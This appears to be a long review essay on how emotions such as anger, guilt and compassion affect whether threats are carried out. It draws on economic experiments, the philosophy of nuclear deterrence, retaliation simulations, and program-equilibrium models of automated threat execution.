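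In one experiment, students who had seen a man cheat punished him with more hot sauce, unless they had also seen a woman cry. Those who had seen her cry gave him about as little as if he had never cheated, even though he had clearly cheated on purpose and hadn't apologised. If threats work the same way, people might drop them because of bad news that has nothing to do with the offence.

The experiment was small, with about 15 students in each version. The students were bystanders who had made no threat, and they gave up nothing by punishing the man. Based on their analysis, the researchers attribute the leniency to compassion, but they measured compassion only after the students had poured the sauce. Some students may have rated themselves as more compassionate because they had just gone easy on someone.

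Condon and DeSteno suggest that compassion might strengthen people's self-control, lead them to look for excuses for the offender, or make them see the offender as more like themselves. They didn't test which of these is right. Excuses or a sense of similarity would make a threatener less likely to punish. Stronger self-control would do so only if the threatener's impulse is to punish, and as we saw with delays, psychologists disagree about whether it is.

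### Less sympathy for unfair people

The students may have felt no sympathy for the cheater himself. Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, tested how people respond to the pain of someone who has treated them badly. Sixteen men and 16 women played a game with two actors. Each volunteer could send an actor 10 points, and the actor could send back up to 10. The researchers tripled the points sent in each direction. One actor returned a lot and the other very little. The volunteers then lay in a brain scanner while coloured signals showed when each actor was getting a painful electric shock.

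When the fair actor was in pain, both men and women showed more activity in part of the brain that also responds to one's own pain, which the researchers interpret as empathy. When the unfair actor was in pain, the men showed no such increase, while the women's response was only slightly weaker than for the fair actor. The men also showed more activity in an area involved in reward when the unfair actor got a shock than when the fair one did. This difference was larger in men who said they wanted revenge more.

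Brain activity is only indirect evidence of what people feel, and with 16 women the study could easily have missed a modest drop in their empathy. The researchers say that the difference between the sexes needs confirming, and that using physical pain may have favoured men. The volunteers also watched the shocks but couldn't choose whether to give them.

A drop in sympathy can change whether someone carries out a threat. Suppose that in the deterrence game Player 2 was certain Player 1 would share, and his θ is 0.03. In the anger model, he would then pay up to 30 cents for each dollar she loses after a grab, and punishing her costs him only about 18 cents per dollar. If he also cares about her and values each of her dollars at more than 12 cents, his sympathy offsets enough of his anger that he accepts the grab. He would accept it if he valued her dollars at 20 cents each, but if the grab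 lowered that value to 10 cents, he would punish her.

So an offence can reduce the sympathy that would otherwise have protected the offender. Compassion should therefore protect innocent people better than it protects offenders. In the hot sauce experiment, people punished the cheater lightly only when someone innocent was crying nearby.

### Guilt towards someone who expected mercy

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, give a formal model of guilt. In their model, you let someone down if your choice leaves them with less money than they expected before the game began. Only the part of the shortfall that you could have avoided counts. A person who wants to avoid guilt chooses whatever gives the highest value of

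own money − γ × how far they let the other person down

where γ (gamma) measures how sensitive they are to guilt. In one of the examples, Ann can take $6 for herself or split it equally with Bob, who was counting on $2. If she takes everything, she lets him down by $2, so her payoff is worth 6 − 2γ to her. She splits the money if γ is greater than 1.5.

Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises & Partnership* (2006) introduced the idea to explain why promises that nobody can enforce still help strangers trust each other and cooperate. We can also apply it to a threat that someone has defied.

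Player 1 gets $17 if Player 2 accepts her grab and nothing if he punishes her. If she was certain that he would accept, punishing her lets her down by $17. If she thought there was an even chance of punishment, she expected $8.50 on average, so punishing her lets her down by $8.50. If she was certain that he would punish her, she expected nothing, so he can't let her down. The more she expected him to accept, the worse he therefore feels about punishing her.

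In the last example, hurting Player 1 after a grab is worth $5.10 to Player 2 and costs him $3, a net gain of $2.10. If he feels guilt but no sympathy, he holds back when γ times her let-down is more than that gain. If she was certain of mercy, a γ of just over 0.12 is enough. A Player 1 who cares only about her average winnings grabs only if she expects more than the $7 she could get by sharing. Punishing her then lets her down by more than $7, so a γ of 0.30 or more always stops him. A clear warning can reduce his guilt but can't remove it unless she grabs without expecting to gain by it.

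A believable threat should therefore be easier to carry out with a clear conscience. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, Player 1s thought punishment was more likely when messages were allowed. If we apply the Player 1s' average estimates to the $17 grab, the let-down falls from about $10 without messages to $6.80 with them. Those who grabbed probably thought punishment was less likely than average, so their let-down would be larger in both cases.

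Oddly, it doesn't matter in the model why the offender expected mercy. A thief who counts on the victim being soft-hearted can make the victim feel as guilty as a friend could. The psychologists whom Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote say people typically feel guilt after hurting "a relationship partner". In the model, γ can be higher for a friend than for a stranger, but it stays fixed during the game, so a grab can't lower it. If people feel less guilt towards someone who has just treated them badly, the model overstates how much guilt protects offenders. Dufwenberg and colleagues asked Player 2s how angry the grabs made them, but not about guilt over punishing.

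Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model people who mind being blamed for letting someone down, rather than letting them down in itself. In their example, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2 and will find out only that her money is gone. If γ is between 1 and 2, and Ann and Bob care about letting her down, they can settle on both leaving the money alone. If they care only about blame, they can't, because Cleo won't know which of them to blame and at least one of them will be tempted to steal. By the same reasoning, a threatener who cares only about blame will find it easier to carry out a threat if several people could have done it.

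### Kept promises and kept threats

We would expect guilt to make people keep promises more often than they carry out threats, because breaking a promise lets down the person who relied on it, while dropping a threat usually does the target a favour.

Ellingsen and Johannesson let people do both. An investor could spend 60 Swedish kronor, then about $8, to create 100 kronor. A partner then proposed how to divide the 100. If the investor rejected the proposal, the partner got nothing and the investor lost the 60. A split of 80 for the investor and 20 for the partner would give each a profit of 20. In some sessions nobody could send a message. In others, either the investor could send one with the investment or the partner could send one beforehand.

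| | No messages | Investor could write | Partner could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Share who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to investor (kronor) | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Investor's average profit (kronor) | −12.9 | −6.4 | +8.8 |
| Explicit commitments, where the investor invested | none | 9 threats | 10 promises |
| Kept when the time came | | 1 of the 5 that partners defied | 10 of 10 |

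Seven of the ten promises were to offer 80 kronor and three were to offer 70. The partners kept them all, even though each could have made more money by offering less. The investors who made threats were much less firm. One threatened to reject anything below 80 and then accepted 30.

If promises and threats were equally likely to be kept, a gap this large would arise by chance only about four times in 1,000. But one of the paper's referees suggested that people may be good at spotting insincere messages, so investors may have trusted only honest promises and partners may have defied only empty threats. Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that anyone could judge sincerity from a short written note, but they accept that settling the question would take another experiment.

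Evidence from larger samples suggests a smaller gap between how often people keep promises and how often they carry out threats. Player 2s in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues carried out 43% of defied threats. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In the first, 63% kept a promise to pay back at least half of €4, although breaking it would have cost them nothing, compared with 22% who paid back money without having promised to. In the second, 54% kept a promise involving a stamp and a postcard. People probably keep promises more often than they carry out threats, but these experiments are too different to show by how much.

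Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the gap by combining a dislike of unequal outcomes with a dislike of going back on one's word. They estimate that going back on one's word feels as bad as losing about 24 kronor, although the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 44. An investor who otherwise cares only about money could credibly threaten to reject any offer below 24. An investor who also minds being one krona behind the partner as much as losing a krona would reject offers below 33 without making a threat, and below 41 after making one. The threat raises the limit by 24 kronor for the first investor but only 8 for the second, because rejecting an offer leaves the investor 60 kronor behind the partner.

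A dislike of inequality has the opposite effect on promises, making larger ones credible. A partner who cares only about money can credibly promise about 24 kronor more than they would otherwise have offered. A partner who is also bothered by being ahead, even if only a quarter as much as by losing money, can credibly promise about 48 kronor more, up to the fair offer of 80. In this experiment, though, the threats always came from the weaker side. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest studying cases where the stronger side threatens and the weaker side promises, as with a kidnapper and a hostage.

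### When guilt favours punishment

Dropping a threat can let down people who were relying on it. A country that guarantees an ally's safety is both threatening the ally's enemies and making a promise to the ally, so backing down breaks that promise.

The guilt model can represent this if we add a third person to the deterrence game. Suppose Player 2 has assured a partner that he will punish any grab, and the partner is counting on $12 that will be lost if Player 2 doesn't. Accepting a grab then lets the partner down by $12, while punishing it lets Player 1 down by a little over $7 if she thought the grab was barely worth the risk. If Player 2 feels no anger and is equally sensitive to both let-downs, he punishes if γ is above about 0.6. Without the partner, guilt would not make him punish Player 1 at any value of γ.

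People may also feel that they owe revenge to the dead. The model doesn't cover this, because the dead have no money to lose. The evidence for such a feeling is mostly anecdotal. The Yanomamö villagers who drank their headman's ashes before raids may have felt a debt to him, but Chagnon describes their feelings as anger and grief.

The closest experimental evidence is about bystanders. In one experiment, 91 students saw an unfair division in which one player kept 80 of 100 points and gave the other 20. Each student could give up some of their own 50 points, which were worth lottery tickets, to take three times as many from the unfair player. Students told that nobody else could punish gave up 14.2 points on average, while those told that two others could also punish gave up 10.6. A separate group who only imagined these situations expected to feel guiltier about doing nothing if they were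 the only possible punisher.

This fits the idea that people punish to avoid feeling guilty towards the victim, but the students may also have held back because they expected the other two to do some of the punishing. In a second experiment with 130 students, the researchers measured anger and guilt directly. Anger helped explain how much people punished, but guilt did not.

A threatener might also feel guilty about breaking their word, even if nobody is worse off. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in what other people expect to receive don't fully explain the effects of promises, and concluded that people want to keep promises for their own sake. If people feel the same way about threats, that would help explain why Player 2s who had made threats punished more often. But Vanberg studied promises, not threats, and in Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment,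 four of the five investors whose threats failed did not carry them out.

The target's guilt can also affect whether a threat is carried out. *The importance of emotions for the effectiveness of social punishment* (2009) reports that punished people often got angry and retaliated, but that guilt reduced their desire to do so. A threatener who expects the target to feel guilty therefore has less reason to fear retaliation for carrying out the threat. But guilt can also lead the target to apologise, and the threatener may then forgive them. In *Predictable and predictive emotions* (2014), Schniter and Sheremeta found that people's emotions after a first game, in which some had promised an investor a return, predicted who would apologise and whether investors would trust their partners again.

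### When compassion favours punishment

Compassion for a victim can make people angrier with whoever caused the harm. In *Compassion magnifies third-party punishment*, Pfattheicher, Sassenrath and Keller (2019) studied how people respond to unjust suffering from causes such as terrorist attacks, sexual assault and war. According to AllPsych's *More Compassionate People Can Prefer Harsher Punishments*, people who felt more compassion for the victims tended to support harsher punishments for the perpetrators. In further experiments, these people also felt more moral outrage, which went with wanting harsher punishment. The link appeared when the injustice was severe but not when it was mild.

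Compassion doesn't always hold back punishment. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2015) looked separately at helping victims and punishing offenders. The Center for Healthy Minds' *A compassionate approach leads to more help and less punishment* gives the overall finding in its title, but quotes Weng as saying punishment can arise from compassion if the aim is to relieve other people's suffering.

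These results may differ because the cheater in the hot sauce experiment had nothing to do with the woman's tears, whereas Pfattheicher and colleagues asked about perpetrators who had caused the suffering themselves. Condon and DeSteno recognised that their experiment left this case open, and thought that a wish to punish the person responsible might offset the effect of compassion. They could test this by repeating the experiment with the woman crying because the man has cheated her out of her money.

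The evidence that compassion can make someone carry out a threat is therefore indirect, because it is much easier to support a harsh sentence that someone else will impose than to give something up to punish a person yourself. Still, a threatener's decision may depend partly on whose suffering they are thinking about. A leader who has just visited the survivors of an attack may be more willing to retaliate than one who has been looking at photographs of the people a counter-attack would kill.

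### Whom the punishment would hurt

When the target is a guilty aggressor, most of these feelings favour carrying out the threat. Compassion for the aggressor's victims adds to the anger, and guilt towards allies who were promised protection can too. Some sympathy for the aggressor may hold the punisher back, though the offence probably weakens it, and so may some guilt if the aggressor expected mercy.

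Often, though, the punishment falls on someone other than the person who defied the threat. In Selten's kidnapping model, a low offer may make the kidnapper angry with the family, but it gives him no reason to feel less sympathy for the hostage. A strike can also hurt customers who have no influence over wages.

The guilt model also gives more weight to unexpected losses. If punishing a grab took another $10 from a bystander who knew nothing about the game, Player 2 would let the bystander down by the full $10, because they were counting on keeping it. Player 1 would lose $17, but if she had taken the threat seriously, she may have expected to keep only a little over $7 of it. Each dollar she lost might therefore count for as little as 41 cents, while the bystander's loss would count in full.

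However, a threatener can avoid some of this guilt by blaming the person who defied the threat. The kidnapper may tell himself that the family killed the hostage by refusing to pay. The model doesn't allow for this excuse, because it counts any let-down he could have prevented, but real people may believe it. None of the experiments described here made people choose between dropping a threat and hurting an innocent person along with the offender. Nuclear retaliation against civilians would pose that choice on a vast scale.

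## Retaliation when deterrence has already failed

Suppose a nuclear attack has destroyed most of a country, and its surviving leader can still fire missiles at the attacker. Firing them would avenge millions of dead but save nobody, and it would kill millions of civilians who had no say in the attack. The leader is in much the same position as Player 2 after a grab, but the emotions for and against retaliating are probably as strong as they could ever be.

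In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the philosopher Kenny argues that striking back would be morally little better than striking first and would not even serve the country's own interests. An attacker that expected the country's leader to agree would have no retaliation to fear.

### Revenge as the motive for a second strike

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) argue in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* that deterrence theory has never properly explained why anyone would retaliate. Deterrence works only if each side expects the other to strike back, yet a leader who weighed only costs and benefits would see nothing to gain from retaliating. If everyone reasoned like this, both sides would expect no retaliation and might race to strike first. Since that hasn't happened, McDermott and colleagues conclude that people believe in retaliation because they recognise the human thirst for revenge, which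 makes people want an enemy to suffer whether or not the suffering achieves anything.

Zagare (2023), in *Double Deterrence*, considers classical deterrence theory inconsistent because it allows the same player to decide rationally at one moment and irrationally at another. According to the revenge theory, people do behave this way, because someone calm enough to be deterred today could be furious enough to retaliate tomorrow.

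Frank and Hirshleifer had argued in the 1980s that vengeful emotions make threats credible, and Schelling had written about the advantages of seeming irrational. In 2017, McDermott and colleagues added an account of which emotion is at work in a nuclear war. They think anger produces measured punishment, which aims to make an offender behave better and leaves room for reconciliation, while hatred produces disproportionate revenge, which aims to make the enemy suffer or to destroy them. After a nuclear attack, there may be no future relationship to improve, so an angry leader might see no point in teaching the attacker a lesson. A leader who hated the attacker would still have a reason to retaliate.

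McDermott and colleagues draw on evidence from several fields. Chimpanzees and bonobos retaliate, both alone and in groups, which suggests that the tendency is at least five to seven million years old. Brain research like the Swiss study described earlier suggests that people find it rewarding to anticipate retaliating. In an experiment on the Arab-Israeli conflict by Halperin and colleagues, making people angry increased their support for compromise, while making them feel hatred reduced it. McDermott and colleagues also mention that some countries station a few advisers on an ally's territory. These advisers couldn't win a battle, but their deaths would enrage the country that sent them, which makes its promise to defend the ally more believable.

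None of this shows that a leader would launch a second strike. A chimpanzee that hits back may drive off a rival and live to benefit. The experiment by Halperin and colleagues measured support for compromise, which is very different from deciding to kill millions of people. McDermott and colleagues say few people doubt that a nuclear attack would provoke a vengeful response, but they don't report measuring what governments or the public expect.

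They also acknowledge that revenge often disappoints people, and suggest it may feel bad because it shows the avenger has failed to change the other person's behaviour. But that explanation fits anger better than hatred, since on their account someone who hates an enemy only wants that enemy to suffer.

The theory is also not entirely clear about whether deterrence depends on emotion. McDermott and colleagues say that the only truly credible part of deterrence is the human drive for revenge, but later say that leaders needn't be hateful as long as their policy promises the certain, automatic, irreversible and disproportionate retaliation that a vengeful person would carry out. If a policy can do this, revenge is one way of making the threat credible, along with the contracts and burned bridges that Schelling described.

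### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Philosophers have asked whether a decent leader could sincerely threaten a second strike. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a country that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The intention would very probably prevent the attack, and the attack and the retaliation would do roughly equal harm. But if the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and the extra fallout might wipe out humanity.

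Kavka assumes that when a disaster of this size and a grave injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as this carries at most a small risk of their doing something inherently evil. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attack would kill 100 million people and the retaliation another 100 million. If the country does not intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 10%, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. If it does intend to, the chance falls to 1% and the expected number of deaths to 2 million, even if it would be certain to retaliate once attacked. Forming the intention is therefore right, although carrying it out would double the death toll.

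Kavka argues that it can be right to intend to retaliate even when retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to intend to do wrong. If a man sets out to murder someone, but the victim dies of a heart attack first, we think the man is as bad as a murderer. Kavka replies that an intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, but the intention to retaliate matters because of its effect on someone else. If it deters that person, the retaliation never happens.

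Other philosophers disagree about the principle. Kenny used it to condemn nuclear deterrence. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but that this isn't one of them. Someone who holds that wrongful intentions are forbidden whatever the consequences can reject Kavka's conclusion, but must then accept the higher risk of an attack.

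A good and rational leader also can't form the intention to retaliate, even though it would be right to form it. A good person treats conclusive moral reasons as settling what to do, and a rational person doesn't intend to do something they believe they will have conclusive reasons not to do. The leader could promise themselves that they would retaliate, but they would know they would have no good reason to keep the promise. Kavka notes that a vengeful person, who wants to punish wrongdoers however much it harms others, doesn't have this difficulty.

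Kavka concludes that a good leader might have a duty to become a worse person. The leader couldn't do this just by deciding to, but could go through something like a re-education programme. Kavka compares such a leader to a lazy but ambitious student who goes to a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. By the same argument, it could be wrong for a country to reform leaders who are already vengeful.

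One objection is that you would probably fail to corrupt yourself, so you should bluff instead. Kavka replies that a leader can do both, and that even a small chance of success is worth having when the stakes are this high. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought it incoherent to say that someone could be justified in sacrificing their moral integrity, because a person who does what is justified has kept it. Kavka answers that a person can do the right thing now knowing that it will make them worse later. But he accepts that bluffing is usually promising, so few real cases may meet all the conditions.

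### Whether carrying it out would be rational

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if a leader forms the intention to retaliate and the attack comes anyway, it could be rational to retaliate even when doing so would otherwise be irrational. In his view, it was rational to adopt the policy because it offered the best prospects, even allowing for the chance that it would fail, and someone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it calls for. Brams and Kilgour think this reasoning is sensible only if an earlier commitment guarantees that the threat will be carried out, in which case the leader no longer has a decision to make.

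Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, replies that Gauthier treats two acts as one. Forming the intention to retaliate can be right even if retaliating later would be wrong. Lewis takes the same view of the officers who would launch the missiles. If deterrence worked as Kavka describes, they would be protecting their country while standing ready to commit a massacre. Lewis writes that such an officer "is a man who does right and would do wrong", and sees no need for a single verdict on him.

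Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tests Gauthier's kind of argument with a story about two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, and enslaves the other by repeatedly threatening to blow up the island. The slave's best escape is to become a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats, because there is no point in threatening such a person. This works until the threat-fulfiller forgets that the slave has changed and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses to hand it over, and both die.

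It was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but Parfit thinks it was plainly irrational to die for a coconut. A disposition can therefore be worth having even if acting on it is sometimes irrational. The same applies to the threat-fulfiller, who gained a slave by acquiring that disposition but nothing by setting off the bomb.

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) says that Gauthier at first accepted that refusing the coconut was rational, and later revised the theory. Parfit borrows an example from Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If every act that results from a useful disposition is rational, then burning them is rational, which Parfit finds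 very hard to believe. He regards such acts as unwelcome side effects of a useful state of mind. A second strike would also be a side effect, because deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up much of his earlier position. In the paper's example, a farmer and his neighbour maintain a lane together, and the farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair if the neighbour stops helping. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out the threat, he ends up worse off than if he had never made it. By contrast, a farmer who promises to return a neighbour's help with the harvest usually still gains after keeping the promise. Gauthier concludes that it can be rational to keep a promise that one would now do better to break, but that it is normally irrational to carry out a failed threat.

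Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A company that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money in one dispute and still benefit from the policy overall. But this reasoning can't justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because carrying it out would harm the threatener more than the policy could ever help. A rational person who understood this couldn't sincerely make such a threat.

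This argument works better against starting a nuclear war than against retaliating in one. A country that has already lost nearly everything may have little more to lose by retaliating, and most of the cost would then fall on other people. On Gauthier's account, that cost counts against retaliation only if the leader cares about those people. Lewis and Parfit's point doesn't depend on how much the leader has left to lose.

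### Rage, pity and what the enemy expects

Kavka's good leader has to work at becoming someone who could retaliate. Rage could produce the same result within minutes, without any reasoning. Lewis points out that to give yourself an intention, you would have to give yourself a desire that makes you want to carry it out. In the frustration model, anger supplies this desire, and an angry Player 2 who punishes a grab is doing what he most wants. Lewis would call this rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with the rest of what the person cares about.

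A leader doesn't need to be angry before an attack to deter one. A calm leader could sincerely intend never to retaliate, and the enemy could still fear that an attack would change the leader's mind. Lewis lists fear of "uncontrolled rage" among the ways to deter without intending to retaliate. Kavka's paradoxes don't arise in such cases because the attack would supply the motive, so no one has to form a wrongful intention or corrupt themselves beforehand. The leader still takes a moral risk by keeping control of the weapons, knowing they may become a person who uses them. Kavka compares this kind of risk to that of a mild-mannered youth joining a violent gang.

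Pity and guilt may give the enemy reason to doubt that a leader would retaliate. Lewis, writing about the Soviet Union, argued that a nuclear counterattack would fall mostly on people who were victims of their own government and obeyed it out of fear. Anyone who pitied them, or expected to feel guilty about killing them, might hold back. But compassion for one's own dead adds to anger at the attacker. Lewis thinks that vengefulness can't be separated from loyalty, at least in people like us, because someone who loves their country will be disposed to harm its enemies. The leader who cares most about the victims may therefore be the hardest for an attacker to predict.

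An attacker would need to be very confident that the leader would show mercy. The stakes for Player 1 in the deterrence game were fairly even, so it took a 59% chance of punishment to deter her. If nuclear retaliation would be 100 times as bad for the attacker as an unanswered attack would be good, a chance of just under 1% would be enough to deter the attack. Even if pity and guilt reduced the chance of retaliation from 90% to 10%, attacking would still be a terrible gamble.

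Lewis argues, without using numbers, that the owners of a large nuclear arsenal have no trouble looking frightening. The much smaller American arsenal of the late 1940s was thought enough to deter Stalin. Lewis therefore thinks nobody needs to intend useless revenge, that intending it is dangerous, and that officers who do should be removed. McDermott and colleagues, by contrast, warn that any doubt about whether retaliation would be automatic and dependable weakens deterrence.

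Lewis is probably right about a large attack on a country's own cities, where even a slim chance of retaliation should be enough to deter the attacker. McDermott and colleagues have a better case where the leader has less reason to be enraged, such as an attack on an ally. Their example is President Obama, who called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line" and then did not act when it was crossed. The calculation that a slim chance is enough also assumes that the attacker has a safe alternative. A government that expects to be attacked tomorrow may strike today even if it is sure that the other side will retaliate.

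Lewis also doubts that a leader could ever know that a counterattack would achieve nothing but revenge. After an attack, the leader would have only a rough idea of what had been destroyed, how many people would survive and how many missiles the enemy still had. A counterattack might destroy some of those missiles or help to stop the war. Lewis thinks that launching one under such uncertainty might well be right, and that real deterrence therefore doesn't involve Kavka's paradoxes. Kavka and Kenny replied that a threat of all-out retaliation still backs up the smaller threats, and that an all-out counterattack could only be revenge. Lewis accepts that an all-out counterattack would never be right, but denies that deterrence depends on anyone intending one.

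This uncertainty also leaves more room for emotion to decide the matter without the leader having to admit it. An enraged leader can tell themselves that a counterattack might save lives, and one who pities the enemy's civilians can tell themselves that it would be useless.

### What people choose in simulations

No leader has had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The closest substitute is The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a nuclear weapons expert. Participants play a newly sworn-in US president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way. They have 15 minutes to choose a response, and the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from Kütt's institute in Hamburg, IFSH. Princeton's Program on Science and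 Global Security reports that the 2021 participants were Princeton students and Washington policy professionals. Weiner and Kütt wrote in a Princeton seminar announcement that the results call into question whether a US president facing an incoming strike would decide rationally.

In the simulation, people decide whether to launch before the enemy's missiles land, so a launch that looks like revenge may have other motives. They might launch to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, because they think a president is supposed to, or because nobody has offered them another option. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that most people choose some form of retaliation when "no launch" isn't listed as an option, but many choose not to launch when it is. In Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*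 (2025), Weiner says that the people who switch are some of those who would otherwise pick the option with the fewest deaths.

If the urge to retaliate were as automatic as McDermott and colleagues suggest, adding one option to a list shouldn't change so many decisions. But these people had not lost anyone, and may not have felt the rage that could make someone ignore the extra option.

Researchers have also surveyed people about using nuclear weapons first. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans considered a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 US troops. About 56% approved if it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 48% if it would kill two million. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues later found that people who favoured punitive policies at home, such as the death penalty, were more likely to support a strike. This suggests that a wish to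 punish plays some part, though people may also have approved in order to save soldiers' lives. In a newer study, women were generally more likely than men to approve, and said they felt more protective of the troops. Similarly, compassion for victims can make people favour harsher punishment.

Officials may be just as easy to sway as other people. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which British parliamentarians and US and British government employees were more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country if they were told that the public supported it.

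Even a perfect survey of officials would give only an average. An attacker would have to predict what one person would do within minutes of learning that millions of their fellow citizens were dead or about to die, and that person's decision might depend on which options an adviser had listed.

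## What changes when a program executes the threat

An attacker has less to predict if no person makes the final decision. In algorithmic precommitment, someone sets up a program to carry out a threat when a fixed condition is met, so nobody has to choose again after the target defies the threat.

The Soviet Union came close to having a machine carry out its nuclear threat during the Cold War with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leaders. If there was none, it treated them as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a bunker. The launch still depended on that official, who might have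 felt rage, pity or doubt, whereas a fully automatic version would have launched by itself.

### What takes the place of anger

Anger gives Player 2 a motive to punish a grab even though it costs him $3. A program follows its instructions, so it punishes even if its owner is calm. The $3 makes no difference unless the programmer included it in the condition for punishing.

Anger also shows on the face, though people read it badly. If a program will carry out the threat, the target may be able to read its code, which is a more reliable guide to what will happen after a grab than any expression. But she has to know that the code she read is what will run, and that its owner can't swap it. If she doesn't know the program exists, it can't deter her, like the secret doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

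An angry person's response depends on what happened and on what revenge would cost. In the earlier experiment, Player 2s punished fewer grabs when it cost them more, and they might also have let off someone who grabbed by accident or apologised. A programmer can include a sliding scale, an exception for accidents or a pause for apologies, but has to think of each beforehand. A program that only follows the rule "reject anything below €4" will reject a low offer even if it was a typing error.

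Finally, anger fades. In the earlier example, Player 2 was willing to pay $3 for revenge for about eight minutes, whereas a program written today will act the same way next year. But its owner still cools down and may want to switch it off. If he can, the target can stall or offer him something to switch it off, as Schelling's seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. A program that nobody can switch off avoids this problem, but it will carry out the threat even when everyone involved can see that doing so is a mistake.

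### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study such commitments with program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the other's code as input and produces a move. Several people had described programs like this before the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

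In the deterrence game, Player 2 could submit this:

```
Read Player 1's program.
If it would grab, punish.
```

Player 1 can find out what Player 2's program does by feeding it a program that always grabs. It punishes the grab, so she submits a program that shares. She gets $7, and any program that grabbed would get her nothing. Player 2 gets $13, the most he can get in this game. Neither would gain by changing programs, so this is a program equilibrium.

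In the ordinary game, Player 2's threat was empty because he could still decide after a grab whether to carry it out. Here he makes his only choice when he submits the program.

Programs don't determine who gets the better deal, however. If Player 1 submits a program that always grabs, the best Player 2 can do is submit one that accepts, and that pair is an equilibrium too. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the program equilibria of any game are the outcomes that give each player at least what they could secure on their own. Player 1 can always secure $7 by sharing, and Player 2 can secure $3 by accepting. The outcome where Player 1 gets $7 and Player 2 gets $13 therefore qualifies, as does the one where Player 1 gets $17 and Player 2 gets $3. Only mutual ruin is ruled out.

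Reading another program can also be hard. If each program predicts the other's move by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that avoid this endless loop by occasionally cooperating without running anything. If each does this 5% of the time, the chain ends after about 20 runs on average. With three players, each program may have to run two others, and the number of simulations can keep growing.

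A simpler method is to compare the code itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best jointly if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits Tennenholtz and three earlier writers with the program "cooperate if the opponent's program is equal to this program, otherwise defect". It contains a promise and a threat, and two copies of it will cooperate. But even a trivial difference in the code triggers the threat, so if two well-meaning programmers wrote it separately with different variable names, their programs would defect against each other.

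Programs of this kind already exist in a limited form. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* gives the example of smart contracts, programs that run on blockchains such as Ethereum and can inspect one another.

### Fewer defiances or more punishments

Grabbing earns Player 1 more than sharing unless the chance of punishment is at least about 59%. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, Player 2s carried out only 43% of defied threats. At that rate, grabbing earns her $9.69 on average and sharing only $7, so she should defy the threat. If a program always carries out the threat, grabbing earns her nothing and she should share. The 43% combines five versions of the game with different stakes, so it only illustrates the point for this version.

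More deterrence doesn't necessarily mean less harm. The harm we should expect from a threat is

chance that the condition is met × chance of execution × damage

where the condition can be met rightly, because someone really defied the threat, or wrongly, because of an error. Replacing a person who carries out 43% of threats with a program that carries out all of them multiplies the middle term by about 2.3. Total harm then falls only if the condition is met less than 43% as often as before.

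In the short games of their experiment, Dufwenberg and colleagues counted 401 threats. Player 1s defied 34% of them by grabbing, and 15% of all the threats ended in punishment. Each punishment destroyed $20, so the average loss was about $3 per threat. A program that punished every grab would do less damage only if grabs, which followed 34% of the human threats, and false alarms together fell below 15% of games. That seems likely if players understood the program, since a grab would always lose them money. But if the program misclassified sharing as grabbing 15% of the time, it would do as much damage as the angry humans did, even if nobody grabbed.

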